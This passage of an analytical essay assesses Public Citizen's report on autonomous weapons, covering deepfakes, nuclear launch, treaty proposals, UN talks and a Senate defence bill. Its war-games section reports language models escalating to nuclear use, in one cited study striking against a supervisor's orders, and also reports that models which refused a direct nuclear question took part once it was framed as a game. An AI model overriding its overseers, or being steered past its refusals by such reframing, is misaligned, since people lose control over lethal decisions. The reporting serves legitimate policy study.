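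Weissman and Wooten suggest that a deepfake could trick enemy troops with a fake order and decide a battle, and that adversaries would copy the technique. Their evidence on deepfakes is a US Special Operations Command procurement document that The Intercept found in March 2023. In it, the command sought a contractor to supply a "next generation of 'deep fake' or other similar technology" for influence operations against countries about as strong as the United States. The passage they quote shows that part of the American military wanted the technology, but it doesn't mention fake orders.

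In the best-known attempt at a fake order, in March 2022, hackers put a video on a Ukrainian broadcaster's website in which President Zelensky seemed to tell his troops to surrender. Zelensky denied it the same day, and the attempt failed. The video was crude, and deepfakes have improved greatly since then. But armies usually send orders through channels that verify the sender, so a convincing face and voice would not be enough to pass off a fake order as real.

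Deepfakes add to the risk of escalation more by casting doubt on genuine messages than by tricking the enemy. Armies have always tried to trick each other, and the law of war permits ruses. But in a crisis, a president might broadcast an order to stop an attack, and the other side might dismiss it as a fake. Weissman and Wooten mention "distrust and confusion" but do not develop the point about genuine messages, which is probably their best argument for a ban that covers both sides.

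### Nuclear launch

Weissman and Wooten call nuclear weapons the "gravest issue" because a launch caused by a software error would be catastrophic for humanity. A 1983 incident that they don't cite illustrates the risk. That September, a computer reported incoming American missiles while the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty. Petrov correctly judged that the warning was false, but an automatic system might have launched missiles in response.

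In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A later administration can drop that promise, so "A.I. Joe" urged Congress to pass the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act. Three Democrats and a Republican introduced the bill in 2023 to stop any automated system from launching a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, though a 2026 Senate bill also has a nuclear clause.

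Weissman and Wooten hoped that an American law would encourage China and Russia to follow. China made a promise without such a law in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now said something similar. These statements are encouraging, but outsiders have no obvious way to check what software a country has connected to its missiles.

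Deterrence is a serious argument for automation. A country that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want a system that strikes back even if they are dead, because an enemy who knows about it has less reason to attack. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 weapons directive, tested part of this idea with Joshua Schwartz in a survey experiment. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), they found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them. But less human control also makes it harder to stop a strike triggered by a false alarm. The United States has less need to take that risk than most countries, since its submarines could retaliate after a surprise attack.

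### War games played by language models

Since 2024, researchers have also had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make decisions in simulated crises. These experiments test AI as an adviser or decision-maker. They provide little evidence about autonomous weapons, because software that steers a drone towards a tank does a very different job.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models by having eight copies of each run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action, from −2 for calming things down to 60 for using nuclear weapons. With GPT-3.5, the average score rose from about 10 to 26 even when the game began without a conflict. All the models built up their forces,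 which looks like the arms race that Weissman and Wooten predict, although the researchers had given some of the countries conflicting goals.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in at most about 0.2 per cent of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7 per cent. That version once explained an attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes carried out against a supervisor's orders.

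Payne, who works at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the models announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Threats more often made the other side escalate than give in. Only Gemini deliberately started an all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

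Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though the scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Payne also built in accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, an accident had turned an already extreme choice into it. Of all the experiments with language models, these accidents come closest to the malfunctioning weapon that Weissman and Wooten fear.

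Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and Scale AI, got much calmer results. They asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, almost always a threat. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

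The two experiments' results differ partly because one counted single answers and the other counted whole games. If a model had a 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn, it would use them at least once in about 32 per cent of 20-turn games. Payne's figures are still two to three times higher. The design of his games probably explains some of the remaining gap, since every game ended with a winner, whereas real governments can settle a crisis with a compromise.

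The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer each time in only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. A model's refusal to answer is weak protection. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

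None of these experiments shows what a president would do with a model's advice. Rivera and colleagues worry that people will rely on such advice and follow it with little thought, so that the model's advice would determine the decision even though a human gives the order. The 2023 bill would not prevent this because it deals mainly with launching the weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 promise goes further because it also requires a human in the loop for informing the president.

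## What treaty does the report call for, and how were its proposals received?

A person can give an order and still leave the important decision to a machine. Weissman and Wooten try to rule this out in their first recommendation, which includes a treaty on autonomous weapons with three main parts:

1. Humans must have control over the use of force.
2. Countries may not use weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, or systems that target people.
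3. Countries must keep any AI system that remains legal under human control.

Weissman and Wooten outline the treaty in only a few lines and refer readers to Stop Killer Robots for the details. Their summary calls for a treaty "banning" autonomous weapons, but their full recommendation calls for one "prohibiting and regulating" them. The outline's three parts fit the second wording because they would outlaw some weapons and set conditions for the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a similar treaty since 2021.

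### What counts as human control?

Weissman and Wooten write that human control "does not mean what the Pentagon is promising". In their view, a person who launches a weapon does not control its use of force if the weapon then decides when, where and how to attack. They also consider general supervision of the weapon insufficient.

They don't explain why, but an example helps. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search an area ten kilometres wide for rocket launchers, and 40 minutes later it finds one parked beside a crowded market. Nobody has decided whether destroying this launcher is worth the lives of the people in the market. The law of war requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military advantage, and the officer could not do that at launch, when the place and time of the attack were still unknown.

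Artillery has a milder version of the same problem. People can walk into the target area while a shell is in the air, but the flight is short and the officer chose the spot. The longer a weapon searches, and the larger the area, the less anyone can know at launch about the eventual attack. The Red Cross would therefore allow some autonomous weapons against military objects, if armies limit the targets, area and time, and a person can step in.

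Read literally, Weissman and Wooten's definition is stricter than that. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, can shoot down incoming missiles by itself. A sailor provides only general supervision, so the gun would fail their test, as would the radar-hunting Harpy. They probably did not mean to ban a ship's last defence against missiles, but they do not explain how the treaty would exempt it.

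### Should the United States go first?

Weissman and Wooten want the United States to make its pledge without waiting for a treaty. Wooten developed the argument in *Deadly and Imminent*, Public Citizen's November 2024 follow-up. She argues that if the country with the largest military refuses to commit itself, other governments will conclude that "all bets are off", but that an American ban would set an example for other countries.

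One precedent is President Nixon's decision in 1969 to renounce biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which was followed by a treaty banning them in 1972. But the Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Biological weapons were also easier to give up because American officials doubted they were much use in war, a doubt few officers now have about drones.

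Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, told The New York Times in 2023 that the United States had to deploy lethal autonomous weapons and inevitably would. He expected rivals to reject any limit and gain an advantage by doing so. As a fallback, Weissman and Wooten say the United States should "at minimum" support negotiations and challenge the other great powers to join. This would not bind the United States before its rivals, so it partly meets Kendall's objection. A pledge that would lapse if China deployed the weapons might meet more of it, but they don't propose one. Research could continue under the pledge, so the United States would not start from nothing if a rival broke its word, but it could still lose a short war before its factories caught up.

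Verification is a harder problem, and Weissman and Wooten do not discuss it. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone may need a person's approval only because of a software setting, which its owner can change after they leave. A treaty can still do some good without inspections. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspections, and armies have mostly respected it, although they had less to gain from those lasers than they have from drones. Weapons could also record why they chose each target. These records would help a government investigate its own forces, but an enemy is unlikely to hand them over during a war.

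On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This makes the objection that nobody can define an autonomous weapon weaker than it was in 2024, although the countries still disagree about what to do with such weapons.

### The UN votes and the talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting this rule.

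The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions on such matters by majority vote, but they are not binding. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for a resolution stressing the "urgent need" to address autonomous weapons, with 4 against and 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, which committed it to little, but it was not among the more than 90 countries that had already expressed support for a treaty.

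Support has stayed high since then. In December 2024, 166 states voted for the resolution in the full General Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. A committee of the Assembly votes first each autumn, usually with slightly lower numbers. In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The coalition's latest count is 163 states in favour.

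In 2025, however, the United States switched to voting against the resolution on autonomous weapons. It also opposed a separate resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. American delegates complained that the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

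According to a senior diplomat cited in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), the American position hardened further in 2026. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, arguing that the law of war already covers these weapons. Russia, India and Turkey agreed. American diplomats formally asked at least six countries to support their position on the draft text, which one diplomat took as a sign that the United States was at least trying to reach a consensus.

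The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nearly 100 supported negotiations on a binding ban, The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported. The United States instead proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

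At 4:30 on the last morning, the delegates announced a compromise to spend 2027 and 2028 trying to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Tariq Rauf, a former nuclear inspection official, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The delegates also avoided the word "negotiate", so the instrument could be a treaty or optional guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

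The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said that governments would now have to work out which weapons to ban and which to regulate. Weissman and Wooten also divide the weapons into those two groups. They wanted the United States to support a binding treaty, but Washington helped prevent a commitment to one.

If the Geneva talks stay blocked, governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the countries that object, and Rauf thinks they are increasingly willing to. He compares this to the Oslo Process, in which a group of countries negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs) without the United States, Russia or China. That treaty had some effect even on countries that stayed out. Textron, an American manufacturer, stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, partly because demand had fallen and the weapons had become controversial. But Russia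 and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2023. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have also left the similar treaty on anti-personnel mines because they fear Russia. A treaty without the main military powers would probably make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but a member that felt threatened might abandon it.

### The Trump–Xi talks

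The United States has been more willing to discuss human control with China directly. Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

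Neither government put Bessent's version into a written statement after the talks. It is also much weaker than the standard Weissman and Wooten want, because an officer who launches a drone and lets it choose its own targets is "involved" in the decision. Still, the fact that Trump and Xi discussed the subject is slight evidence against the view that rivals would never accept limits.

### How people responded to the report

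*A.I. Joe* got sympathetic coverage from two left-leaning outlets, Common Dreams and Salon. Salon also interviewed scholars, including Moses, who rejected part of the report's moral argument. Common Dreams mostly quoted the report and included no critics. It added that Russia had used autonomous drones in Ukraine and that "the age of the killer robot is here". Two months earlier, Stop Killer Robots' own researchers had been more cautious and had not verified any such use.

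In March 2024 Public Citizen and 13 other groups wrote to Hicks and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, asking the Pentagon to declare its opposition to autonomous weapons or, failing that, to promise that Replicator would not use any. The signatories included peace organizations, the United Church of Christ and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI. Public Citizen's *14 Civil Society Groups Call on the Pentagon To Clarify Replicator Program* contains the full letter.

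The groups were responding to an ambiguous answer from Hicks about whether Replicator's "attritable autonomous" systems were weapons. She said that the terms were "not synonymous" and that the systems had many other uses, which left open whether some would be weapons and whether those weapons would pick their own targets. The signatories argued that this ambiguity could start an arms race. That is plausible, since a rival that does not know what the Pentagon is building may prepare for the worst. Pentagon officials, however, worried that saying more would tip off adversaries.

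The Pentagon had not replied by November 2024, when Wooten published *Deadly and Imminent*. She shows more fully than the first report how hard the Pentagon worked to keep Congress's support, with nearly 40 briefings on Replicator in less than a year. She also deals well with the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon's directive leaves undefined. It could mean only that a person decided to deploy the weapon and broadly supervised it. She illustrates this by quoting David Petraeus, a former CIA director, who expected that humans would one day tell a machine, "You're free to take action".

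But Wooten is less careful about Replicator itself. She claims in her summary that "all signs point to" killer robots, yet later writes that it is unclear whether the systems are meant for killing at all. At least one of them certainly was, since the Switchblade 600 is an exploding drone. The real question was whether a person would choose its targets. Her main new evidence that autonomous killing "is the plan" is a speech by Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, who said that society needs people like him "who don't lose any sleep making tools of violence". The remark is alarming, but it presumably applies just as well to drones that a person steers.

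In 2026 Weissman signed a public statement about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label Anthropic challenged in court.

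Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower than Weissman's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, but that they might one day be critical for national defence. Weissman and Wooten would reject even a reliable autonomous weapon if it targeted people.

### The Senate's defence bill

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put rules for autonomous weapons into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the text to a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The association does not mention Public Citizen as an influence.

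The bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09, and would make the directive's review process law. Wooten had asked Congress to do something similar, though she also wanted tighter rules. A law would be harder for the Pentagon to drop than its own policy, which Trump has ordered it to update.

The committee tried to make the phrase more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets and send operators enough data to monitor it. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These are real improvements, especially the records, since the military now says it can't tell which past strikes relied on AI. But the office that checks the tests might struggle to do so, because the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's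 budget by two-thirds.

Weissman and Wooten would still not regard this as human control, because the bill requires that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force but not that a person approve each attack. The 14 groups had already rejected that standard, writing that autonomous weapons are unethical "no matter whether a human is 'ultimately' responsible". The requirement that operators can intervene could be stricter than it looks, because an operator cannot call off a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed. How strict it is would depend largely on whether an automatic safety mechanism, such as one that aborts the drone's attack after a set time, would satisfy it.

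The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous systems and largely endorsed its adoption of lethal autonomous weapons. It disagreed completely with Weissman and Wooten about adopting those weapons.

The bill came much closer to the report's second recommendation. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as the expired 2023 nuclear bill would have done. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal for a broader ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. A president could therefore still receive a list of targets from an AI model before deciding whether to launch.

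POGO (2026), a group that investigates government waste, described the defence bill as "almost done". The House of Representatives has its own version, H.R. 8800 (House Armed Services Committee, *FY27 NDAA Resources*). Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it, so negotiators could still remove or weaken the sections on AI. The Senate version would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. In their memo of 30 November, the Pentagon's planners were still preparing in case Congress did not approve a new command, which suggests the bill had not become law by then.
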